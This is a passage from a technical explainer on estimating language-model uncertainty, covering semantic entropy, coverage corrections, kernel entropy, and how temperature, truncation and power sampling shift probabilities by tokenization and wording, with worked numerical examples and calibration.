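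Early answers are harder to find in smaller models. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to predict the final answer letter from the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MMLU questions. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the predictions were right 29.4% of the time, barely better than the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the activations predicted that option far better than they predicted the final answer. A signal that looks like an early decision may only reflect the option the model is about to discuss.

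Reading the letter probabilities after the reasoning solves the timing problem, but the top letter then mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, while the probabilities of the other letters depend more on the model. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models reasoning texts written by one another and had them judge how two sentences relate, using examples that 100 people had each labeled. On one set of examples, the choice of reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy. But the model that read the text explained 83% of the variation in how closely the letter probabilities matched the spread of human answers.

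As with any hidden text, a probability given the question alone has to average over the possible reasoning texts $r$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model concludes that the answer is B in 70% of its reasoning texts and A in the other 30%, then gives the letter it chose a probability of .99 and the other letter .01. The model looks almost certain after any single reasoning text, but the overall probability of B is .70 × .99 + .30 × .01, or about .70. Sampling complete replies and counting their final answers estimates this overall probability directly.

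## Does grouping sampled answers by meaning recover the model's uncertainty?

Counting final answers is easy when every answer is a letter. When answers are in ordinary language, a program that counts exact strings treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so the answers must first be grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues revised a year later, automates this grouping. With perfect grouping and unlimited samples, it removes exactly the uncertainty that comes from phrasing. Real estimates usually use about ten samples and an imperfect grouping program, and they can be off by more than a nat.

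### How the algorithm works

The program samples several answers to the same question and tests pairs of them for *entailment*. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. It groups "It's Paris" with "The capital is Paris", but not "Paris" with "Paris or Lyon", because "Paris or Lyon" doesn't entail "Paris".

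Kuhn and colleagues used a separate small language model, DeBERTa-large, to make these judgments. It was trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. When they checked its groupings by hand on 300 generated answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. Since sameness of meaning is transitive, the program only has to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group.

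The program then estimates the probability of each meaning class $c$ in one of two ways:

$$\hat P_{\text{lik}}(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in D_c} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s \in D} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad \hat P_{\text{count}}(c \mid x) = \frac{m_c}{M}$$

In the likelihood-weighted version on the left, $D$ is the set of distinct strings in the sample and $D_c$ contains those that belong to class $c$. In the count-based version on the right, $m_c$ of the $M$ sampled answers belong to $c$. Either way, the semantic entropy is

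$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}(x) = -\sum_c \hat P(c \mid x) \log \hat P(c \mid x)$$

Suppose ten draws from the running example give "Paris" six times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" once. Counting gives Paris a probability of .90 and an entropy of 0.33. The likelihood-weighted version adds the probabilities of the two Paris strings, .40 and .25, and divides by .85, the total for all three strings, which gives .76 and an entropy of 0.55. The true values are .80 and 0.50. Counting's estimate for Paris is too high because "Lyon" came up less often than expected. The weighted estimate is too low because "The capital is Paris" never came up.

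The weighted version has to count each distinct string only once. If a program adds a string's probability every time it is drawn, common strings get too much weight, because they are drawn more often and also add more each time. With many draws, the estimate for Paris would then approach .86 instead of .80. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would also give .86.

The 2023 paper's last step was to average $-\log P(c \mid x)$ over the classes found, with equal weight for each class, whereas the 2024 version weights each class by its probability, as in the formula above. Equal weighting gives 0.92 in the running example, because Lyon counts as much as Paris.

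### What grouping removes

If every string belongs to exactly one meaning class, its probability is the probability of the class times the probability of that wording within the class. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging over all strings gives

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_c P(c)\, H(\text{strings} \mid c)$$

The last term is the average entropy of phrasing within a meaning. In the running example, the three wordings in the Paris class have probabilities of .50, .31 and .19 within that class, so their entropy is 1.02 nats. Lyon has only one wording, so its entropy is zero. The average is .80 × 1.02 + .20 × 0 = 0.82 nats, which equals the difference between the string entropy (1.32) and the semantic entropy (0.50).

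Semantic entropy therefore can't exceed string entropy. The phrasing term usually differs between questions, so the two measures can rank questions differently. Suppose a model would answer one question with ten equally likely wordings of the same fact, and another with four equally likely facts in one wording each. The first question looks more uncertain by string entropy (2.30 against 1.39), but its semantic entropy is 0, while the second's is still 1.39.

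### The first experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict which answers were wrong. They used OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA, where the model answers from a passage. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of .83 on TriviaQA and .77 on CoQA, and it predicted errors better than entropies computed over strings. On TriviaQA, ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 3.89 meaning classes when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the classes gave an AUROC of .79 there, so the number of distinct meanings provided most of the predictive power.

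Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to sentence-length answers from six post-trained models in the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The five question sets covered trivia, Wikipedia passages, Google searches, the life sciences and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of .790, compared with .698 for *P(True)*, the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, and .687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal representations. The classifier did even worse when the questions differed from those it was trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training on labeled answers.

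For the biographies mentioned earlier, they asked questions about single claims instead of regenerating whole sentences. With whole sentences, the model might have described the person's family one time and profession the next, and grouping by meaning would have counted this change of topic as uncertainty about facts.

### Meanings the sample missed

Ten samples often miss some of the meanings a model could express. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with a distribution in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. With five meanings, ten samples miss about one on average.

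Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species from a small catch. A species caught only once suggests that others remain uncaught. The *Good–Turing* estimate of coverage, the share of probability that belongs to the classes already seen, is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{M}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of classes that appear exactly once. The *Chao–Shen* estimator uses it to correct the entropy:

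$$\hat H = -\sum_c \frac{\hat C \hat p_c \log(\hat C \hat p_c)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_c)^M}$$

Here $\hat p_c$ is the observed share of class $c$. Multiplying it by $\hat C$ reserves some probability for unseen classes. The denominator is the chance that a class of that size appears at least once in $M$ draws. Dividing by it gives more weight to the rare classes that did appear, to account for similar ones that didn't.

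Suppose ten sampled answers are six for Paris, two for Lyon, one for Nice and one for Marseille. The ordinary entropy estimate is 1.09 nats. Two classes appear only once, so the estimated coverage is .80, and the corrected entropy is 1.42 nats.

The Good–Turing estimate breaks down when all ten answers differ, because coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They compared the estimators on ten samples, using the likelihood-weighted entropy from 100 samples as a stand-in for the truth. These are the mean squared errors for Llama 3.1 8B:

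| Questions | Counting | Chao–Shen | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several facts per question) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (Wikipedia) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (many acceptable answers) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

An error of 1.68 means that an estimate was typically off by 1.3 nats, and even the combined estimator was typically off by 0.9 nats on the biomedical questions. The true errors may be larger, since 100 samples can also leave out some meanings.

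Weighting by likelihood didn't fix the underestimate. The weighted and count-based versions gave nearly the same distributions on average, although the weighted one was distorted less when a very rare meaning appeared. Dividing by the total probability of the sampled strings gives every unseen answer a probability of zero, just as counting does. Without that division, the ten draws in the running example would still show a missing probability of .15.

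Another remedy is to steer generation toward answers with new meanings, as *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) does, so that a small sample covers more meanings. Because these answers are no longer ordinary draws from the model, their frequencies can't serve as probabilities without a correction.

A more accurate entropy estimate isn't necessarily better at finding errors. The combined estimator found errors better than the other versions of semantic entropy did, but McCabe and colleagues got even better results using only the estimated number of meanings.

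### Weights adjusted for length

The likelihood-weighted formula above uses string probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues replaced them with length-normalized values, which amounts to using $P(s \mid x)^{1/N}$ for an answer of $N$ tokens. These weights are no longer the model's probabilities. In the running example, if we treat each word as a token and ignore the end marker, they are:

| String | Tokens | Probability | Length-normalized weight |
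|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | .40 | .40 |
| "It's Paris" | 2 | .25 | .50 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 4 | .15 | .62 |
| "Lyon" | 1 | .20 | .20 |

The least probable string now has the largest weight, and the weights sum to 1.72. After rescaling, Paris gets .88 and the semantic entropy is 0.36 instead of 0.50. If the model worded its other answer as "I think the answer must be Lyon", with the same probability of .20, that answer's weight would rise to .79, Paris would get .66 and the entropy would be 0.64. The probabilities of the two meanings are .80 and .20 in both cases, so the entire change comes from the length of the Lyon answer.

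Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that length normalization has little theoretical justification. In the 2023 experiments it made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where they are very short. As the sample grows, the count-based estimates, unlike the length-normalized ones, approach the true probability of each meaning under whatever distribution the software samples from. Counting also predicted errors about as well, so there is little reason to prefer the length-normalized weights.

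### When the groups are wrong

Drawing more samples can't correct grouping errors, which raise the entropy when they split one meaning into two and lower it when they merge two meanings. If the entailment model kept "The capital is Paris" apart from the other two Paris answers, the semantic entropy of the running example would be 0.89 instead of 0.50. If it put every answer in one group, the entropy would be zero.

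It is sometimes unclear whether two answers belong in the same group. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the date, so the program put them in separate groups and the model seemed uncertain. For the biographies, the researchers relaxed the rule and merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule isn't transitive, because it would merge "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. The groups could therefore depend on the order in which the program reads the answers.

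Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that such mistakes are the main weakness of the approach. They tested common ways of comparing answers on sets of 1,000 pairs. These included entailment models and *embeddings*, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

| Method of comparison | Example of the kind of pair | Same answer? | Average similarity |
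|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | "It is Paris." / "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | Yes | .29 |
| Entailment model | "The capital of France is Paris." / "Paris" | Yes | .27 |
| General-purpose embeddings | "The capital is Paris" / "The capital is Madrid" | No | .91 |
| The language model's own internal representations | "Paris is the capital." / "Madrid is the capital." | No | .87 |

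Entailment models tended to split answers that differed in length, while embeddings tended to merge contradictory answers that shared most of their words.

To replace them, Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question together with one answer. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had a larger model mark each one as right or wrong. Training then pulled pairs of right answers together and pushed apart right and wrong answers to the same question. The wrong answers often differed from the right ones only in the key fact, so similar wording wasn't enough to bring two answers together.

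They tested the encoder on 18 combinations of models and question sets, half involving images and none used in training. Semantic entropy's average AUROC rose from .610 to .726. On TriviaQA it rose from .577 to .840, and on WebQuestions from .488, slightly worse than guessing, to .719. Across seven uncertainty scores, the new encoder did better in 120 of 126 comparisons. It also cut the time spent comparing answers from over a second to about 0.03 seconds per question, because it processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair.

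These large gains came from changing only the comparison, which is strong evidence that grouping errors matter. However, they were measured against a low baseline that used a conventional entailment model. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in their main experiments, after finding that it agreed well with human raters. The training method also treats all right answers to a question as equivalent, which fails for prompts such as "Name a city in France".

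### Degrees of similarity

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision on pairs such as the date and the year. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the groups with degrees of similarity. They record the similarity of every pair of answers in a matrix $K$, called a *kernel*, scaled so that its diagonal sums to one. They then compute the *von Neumann entropy*, a quantity from quantum physics:

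$$\mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$, which describe how the answers' weight divides among independent directions of meaning. With two answers of similarity $a$, the kernel and its eigenvalues are

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & a \\ a & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_{1,2} = \frac{1 \pm a}{2}$$

When the answers have nothing in common, $a=0$ and the entropy is 0.69, the same as for two equally likely meanings. It falls to 0.56 at $a=0.5$, 0.20 at $a=0.9$, and 0 when the meanings are identical.

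To build the kernel, Nikitin and colleagues link the answers in a network. For each direction between two answers, entailment adds 1 to the strength of the link, a neutral judgment adds 0.5 and a contradiction adds nothing. The date and the year in the BSkyB example would get 1.5 out of a possible 2. The best-performing version, the *heat kernel*, measures similarity by how readily heat would spread between two answers along the links:

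$$K \propto e^{-tL}$$

Here $L$ is the network's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links, and $t$ is how long the heat spreads. Answers that share neighbors count as similar even if their direct link is weak.

The formula gives ordinary semantic entropy when answers in the same group are completely similar and answers in different groups are completely dissimilar, because each group then contributes one eigenvalue equal to its probability.

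Nikitin and colleagues tested the method on 12 models and five question sets. The heat kernel won most of the 60 comparisons with semantic entropy. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 2 70B Chat:

| Questions | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Heat kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | .74 | .86 | .87 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | .71 | .78 | .78 |
| SQuAD | .66 | .69 | .71 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | .62 | .74 | .76 |
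| TriviaQA | .77 | .76 | .84 |

Kernel entropy was clearly better than semantic entropy here, but P(True) nearly matched it on every set except TriviaQA. For Falcon 40B on Natural Questions, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at .78 to .76.

Semantic entropy is computed from a probability for each meaning, so we can read off the .80 for Paris. Kernel entropy with a graded kernel gives only the overall spread, not the probability of any particular answer, which makes it less useful for interpreting a model's probabilities. The result also depends on $t$, which the researcher chooses.

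Other methods keep the groups but form them from embeddings. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, look for groups that are compact and well separated, and represent each by one of its answers so a person can inspect the result. They report performance close to that of entailment-based grouping on five question sets. However, their procedure forms a single group only when all the embeddings are virtually identical. Ten wordings of "Paris" would normally end up in at least two groups, so the entropy would be above zero even though they all mean the same thing. They also tuned the grouping thresholds for each model and question set using answers known to be right or wrong, which the original method doesn't need.

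*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) lets an answer belong partly to several groups. In its example, a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia nine times and Canberra once. Partial membership changes the shares from .90 and .10 to .87 and .13. The method then raises the uncertainty score further if the largest group is small or loosely connected, and here the increase is enough for the system to withhold the wrong answer. On TriviaQA, the full method had an AUROC of .88, compared with .65 for token entropy. Because of these adjustments, the method's score is better understood as a warning signal than as an estimate of the entropy over meanings.

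### How it compares now

Semantic entropy is no longer clearly the best way to predict errors. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compared methods on 12 open models that answer questions about images. The table shows each method's average AUROC by answer length and its compute relative to generating a single answer. Token entropy is the highest entropy at any token of an answer generated at temperature 1.

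| Method | Cost | Short | One sentence | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 2× | .75 | .64 | .57 | .67 |
| P(True) | 2× | .69 | .72 | .72 | .71 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11× | .73 | .64 | .72 | .71 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11× | .76 | .68 | .74 | .74 |

Grouping answers by meaning gains little when the answers are short, because short answers have few paraphrases. Long answers have many, and token entropy does badly on them. Sampling-based methods had an advantage on long answers, but it disappeared for the largest models. With 26 to 72 billion parameters, P(True) scored .76 and kernel language entropy, which is sampling-based, scored .72.

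Small differences in such rankings may not be reliable. Most researchers use a program to decide which answers are correct, but Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found that only 23% of the papers that did so had checked the program against human judgments. They ranked seven uncertainty scores using human judgments of four models' answers to three sets of 100 questions. When they replaced the human judgments with those of a poor automatic judge, the score that had ranked first often fell to between fourth and sixth place. Under the human judgments, semantic entropy was neither the best nor the worst score for any of the 12 pairings of model and question set. Entropy over strings was the worst in nine of them, which supports the original argument for grouping by meaning.

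### Wrong answers that never vary

Semantic entropy is zero for a model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, just as it is for a model that always answers "Canberra". More samples or better grouping wouldn't distinguish the two models, because zero is the correct entropy when a model's answers don't vary in meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. *Position*, a 2026 paper, argues more broadly that most methods for estimating language models' uncertainty are just forms of clustering and measure consistency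 instead of correctness.

Errors that a model repeats in every sample limit the AUROC. Suppose that 60% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones have zero entropy (invented numbers). Even if every other wrong answer had higher entropy than every right one, the AUROC would be .86. The high scores in the experiments show that many errors in those tests varied from draw to draw, but not that an answer with zero entropy can be trusted.

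The adjustments described above don't help either. Karimi and colleagues multiply the odds of uncertainty by a factor, so a score of zero stays at zero. Their system withheld "Sydney" only because "Canberra" had appeared once in the sample.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* uses other models to supply the missing information. When one model keeps giving the same answer, a small group of similar models disagrees with it more often if the answer is wrong. This can expose a mistake that only one model makes, but not a misconception they all share. Because the method measures disagreement between models, it can help detect wrong answers without revealing anything more about the first model's own uncertainty.

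Conversely, semantic entropy can be high because a question has many right answers. A model asked to name a city in France might answer Paris, Lyon, Nice or Marseille with equal probability. Its semantic entropy would be 1.39, even though every answer is right. The entropy correctly measures the spread of the answers, but the model need not be uncertain about French geography.

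## Why do low temperature and truncation favour some words and some meanings?

Lowering the temperature or truncating changes how often each answer appears in a sample. The change depends partly on the probability the model assigns to each answer, but also on how the tokenizer splits the answer and how many ways it can be worded.

### Dividing one choice into steps

Sampling from the raw distribution gives each option the same probability whether the model selects it in one step or several. Suppose Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles and Cathryn are equally likely to speak next in a script. If every name is a single token, each has a probability of 20%. If the first letter is a separate token, the model first selects A (20%), B (40%) or C (40%), then completes the name. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives every name 20% again.

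Other sampling settings break this equality when the first letters are separate tokens:

| Setting | Alice | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | 20% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 17.4% | 20.7% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Top-k with $k=2$ | 0% | 25% |
| Temperature 2 | 26.1% | 18.5% |

Alice loses probability at low temperatures only because no other name starts with A. If each name were a single token, changing the temperature would not change the names' probabilities. Top-k would still keep only two names, but it would choose them by breaking a five-way tie.

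A temperature of $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. The token B has the combined probability of Bob and Blake, so the power applies to their sum. At a temperature of 0.5, B's weight before rescaling is (.2 + .2)², or .16. Squaring each name's probability first and then adding would give .2² + .2², or .08. The two orders always agree only when the exponent is 1, which leaves the raw distribution unchanged.

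### Does this happen in trained models?

The blogger who devised the example of the five names also tested the effect with nanoGPT, a program for training small models like GPT-2. The blogger trained two models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using a different tokenizer for each. One tokenizer used ordinary byte-pair encoding. The other always made an initial "c" a separate token, so "cat" became "c" and "at". Each model generated 1,000 texts of 200 characters at each sampling setting.

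With raw sampling, the two models produced words beginning with "c" about equally often. With top-k at $k=200$, the model with the separate "c" token produced about three percentage points more of them. Adding a temperature of 0.8 widened the gap to six points (10% of all words versus 4%). Top-k alone has an effect because an unusual word is rarely among the 200 most likely tokens, whereas the token "c" nearly always is.

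In a smaller test on Shakespeare, the share of "c" words reached 43% at a temperature of 0.1, and the output often mentioned clowns and Capulets. A reader who reran a version of this test got only 7%, so the size of the effect at very low temperatures is uncertain.

Commenters objected that real tokenizers keep common words whole. Since "cat" is normally one token, a model has no reason to give "c" the combined probability of every word that starts with it. The blogger replied that the experiment forced the split to demonstrate the mechanism, which should also affect words that real tokenizers do split, such as rare names and many words beginning with "un" or "non". This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how large the bias is in existing models.

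Keeping words whole doesn't remove the problem for phrases. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) imagine a model choosing between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with a probability of .30, while irrelevant answers share the remaining .10. Because two actions start with "tap", that first token has a probability of .60, compared with .30 for "close". At a temperature of 0.5, if we treat the irrelevant answers as a single token, the probability of each "tap" action rises to .39 and that of "close door" falls to .20. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the probability of "close door".

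Changing the temperature one token at a time can even reverse its usual effect on variety. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature increases the entropy of a single choice, but warn that this may not hold for text generated in steps. Suppose one first token has a probability of .90 and leads to 100 equally likely texts, while another has a probability of .10 and leads to only one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 moves probability towards the single text, so the entropy over complete texts falls from 4.47 to 4.02 nats.

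### Meanings with many wordings

The number of wordings matters even when every answer is a single token. Suppose someone asks a model whether a bridge is safe, and it answers "No" with probability .40, and "Yes", "Certainly" and "Definitely" with probability .20 each. The three answers that mean the bridge is safe have a total probability of .60.

At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Squaring gives "No" a weight of .16 and the three positive answers .04 each, or .12 together. After rescaling, a negative answer has a probability of .57 and a positive one .43, so the meaning that was less likely is now more likely. Top-k with $k=2$, applied to the original probabilities instead, would keep "No" and one of the positive answers, which would give "No" a probability of .67.

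If a meaning has total probability $P$, split evenly over $n$ wordings, then raising each wording's probability to the power $\alpha$ gives the meaning a weight of

$$n\left(\frac{P}{n}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{P^{\alpha}}{n^{\alpha-1}}$$

Having three wordings instead of one therefore divides a meaning's weight by 3 when $\alpha=2$ and by 27 when $\alpha=4$. In the bridge case, an exponent of 4 raises the probability of "No" to .84. At temperatures above 1, the exponent is below 1 and the bias favors the meaning with more wordings. A temperature of 2 raises the probability of a positive answer from .60 to .68.

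Low temperature and truncation make the model give a different answer more often. Surface form competition has a similar cause, but it arises when a test compares only some of the wordings, and it doesn't change the model's behavior.

### Sharpening whole texts

One way to remove the dependence on steps is to apply the exponent to complete texts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the result a *power distribution*:

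$$p_\alpha(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

They prove that sampling each token at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ doesn't generally produce this distribution. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a small example with two tokens, a and b. The first token is a with probability .60. After a, the next token is a with probability .90, and after b, both tokens are equally likely.

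| Text | Raw | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | .54 | .684 | .777 |
| ab | .06 | .008 | .010 |
| ba | .20 | .154 | .107 |
| bb | .20 | .154 | .107 |

Texts starting with b have a total probability of .308 at a temperature of 0.5 but only .213 under the power distribution. The first figure depends only on the probabilities of the first tokens, .60 and .40, while the second is lower because it also depends on the probabilities of the continuations, and neither continuation of b is very likely.

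Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, derive the factor that ordinary temperature omits. To sample from the power distribution one token at a time, we have to raise each token's probability to the power, then multiply it by the sum of the probabilities of all its continuations, each raised to the same power. That sum is .9² + .1², or .82, after a, and .5² + .5², or .50, after b. The first tokens therefore have weights of .36 × .82 = .295 and .16 × .50 = .080, and dividing by their total gives b its probability of .213. Temperature sampling comes close to the power distribution when this factor is nearly the same for all candidate tokens.

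These sums also limit what we can recover from saved probabilities. *Surprise Masking* (2026) points out that a string's raw probability isn't enough to calculate its probability at another temperature, because the rescaling depends on the full distribution at every step.

The power distribution uses only the probabilities of complete texts, so it doesn't matter how the tokenizer divides them. All five names keep a probability of 20%, and the three actions stay equally likely. If one string has several tokenizations, we have to add up their probabilities before applying the exponent. Truncation with global normalization, which Gareev and colleagues tested, also rescales once over whole texts, but it still depends on the tokenizer because top-k would cut the token A, and Alice with it.

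Sharpening whole texts doesn't remove the dependence on wording, however. Suppose the three positive answers about the bridge were instead "Yes", "Yes, certainly" and "Yes, definitely", with the same probability of .20 each. They now share a first token, which changes the effect of temperature but not that of the power distribution:

| Method | Probability of a positive answer, different first tokens | Probability of a positive answer, same first token |
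|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | .60 | .60 |
| Temperature 0.5 | .43 | .69 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 |
| Power distribution, $\alpha=2$ | .43 | .43 |

The power distribution is consistent, but it consistently favors the meaning that the raw distribution considers less likely.

### Is the penalty useful?

Karan and Du consider it an advantage to prefer tokens with a few likely continuations. In a reasoning problem, a token that leads to many unlikely continuations may be a mistake. But a correct statement that can be worded in many ways also has many unlikely continuations, and the exponent penalizes the mistake and the correct statement equally.

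They approximate the power distribution by repeatedly comparing the current text with a new version, as Gareev and colleagues did for global normalization, but they make each new version by regenerating the text from a random point. With $\alpha=4$, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 49.6% to 74.8%, but generated about nine times as many tokens. Ordinary low-temperature sampling reached 69.0%, so most of the gain didn't require sharpening whole texts.

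The gain isn't reliable on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 problems from the AIME competition, and accuracy was 10.0%, the same as with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On 30 newer problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, about the same as with greedy decoding. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

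In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) offer a possible explanation. Sharpening can improve accuracy only if the texts it favors are right more often, but on most of their six benchmarks, the more probable responses to a given prompt were no more likely to be correct on average than the less probable ones. MATH500 was the exception.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, sampled eight reasoning texts for each problem, where several texts could lead to the same answer. They compared an ordinary majority vote with one that weighted the texts to imitate a power distribution with $\alpha=4$. Weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In one setting, it raised the average probability of a correct answer from .433 to .464, but the correct answer went from leading its strongest rival by an average of .132 to trailing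 it by .072. One very probable wrong text can outweigh several moderately probable correct ones, just as "No" outweighed the three positive answers.

In the worst case, the score of a small Nemotron model fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% it got from a single ordinary sample. This suggests that the texts with the most weight were worse than average, so the loss of support from multiple texts probably isn't the whole explanation.

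### Adding up before sharpening

If the exponent comes after the addition, different routes to an answer no longer compete. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, apply it to the total probability of each final answer $a$, summed over all reasoning texts $r$:

$$p(a \mid x) \propto \left(\sum_r P(r, a \mid x)\right)^{\alpha}$$

To approximate this, they sample several reasoning texts and write one answer token by token. In the simplest version, they multiply each candidate token's probabilities after the different texts, so a token scores high only if it is probable after most of them. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B scored up to 93.9% with this method, compared with 89.0% for power sampling and 88.4% for a majority vote. The majority vote was slightly better on mathematics problems, where a program can easily recognize equivalent answers.

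How much of the exponent comes before the addition can change which answer wins. *ReSight-SMC* (2026) squares the probabilities of whole texts, adds them up for each answer and squares the totals. In its example, the three answers A, B and C have weights in the ratio 27:32:25 after the first squaring and addition. These figures fit a model with three texts of relative probability 3 that lead to A, two of 4 that lead to B, and one of 5 that leads to C:

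| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw probabilities | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Square, add, then square again | 729 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Raise to the fourth power, then add | 243 | 512 | 625 |

The raw distribution favors A, the two-stage method favors B, and sharpening whole texts favors C.

The formula from Arzhantsev and colleagues sums over the reasoning texts that lead to one exact answer, but it still counts different wordings of the final answer separately. To avoid that, we would have to add up the probabilities within each meaning class before applying the exponent. With $\alpha=2$, the probability of a positive answer about the bridge would then rise from .60 to .69, and that of Paris in the running example from .80 to .94. Both meanings would remain the most probable, but only an exponent of 1 would leave their probabilities unchanged.

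## When do meaning-level probabilities match how often the model is right?

Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings gives Paris a probability of .80 in the running example. That figure is a good forecast only if the model's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a probability of .80, for example, are right about 80% of the time. Base models that answer directly mostly seem to be calibrated, although nobody trains them to be, while post-trained models and models that reason first often aren't.

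### Calibration over tokens and over meanings

A model is calibrated over tokens if, of all the tokens it gives a probability of .40, about 40% are the ones that actually come next. Base models usually come close to this. To extend the idea to whole answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, take the most probable meaning class for each question and call its probability the *semantic confidence*:

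$$C(x) = \max_c P(c \mid x), \qquad \Pr(\text{top class is right} \mid C(x) = q) = q \ \text{ for every } q$$

The equation on the right defines calibration. It applies to a set of questions, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. A model that has a confidence of .60 on every question and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

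Calibration over tokens doesn't guarantee calibration over meanings. Suppose every answer is a single token, and a model faces two kinds of question equally often (invented numbers):

| Kind of question | Token | Model's probability | How often it comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of one answer | Answer A, first wording | .40 | 30% |
| | Answer A, second wording | .40 | 30% |
| | Answer B | .20 | 40% |
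| Three different answers | Answer C | .40 | 50% |
| | Answer D | .40 | 50% |
| | Answer E | .20 | 0% |

On average, tokens with a probability of .40 come next 40% of the time, and those with a probability of .20 come next 20% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated over tokens. But its semantic confidence in answer A is .80, and that answer is right only 60% of the time.

### Why training might calibrate meanings anyway

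Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should remove errors like this, because fixing them would lower the training loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of .70 on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by .64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the confidence to .60. This wouldn't change the odds between wordings of the same answer, and it would reduce the average loss by about 0.023 nats per question.

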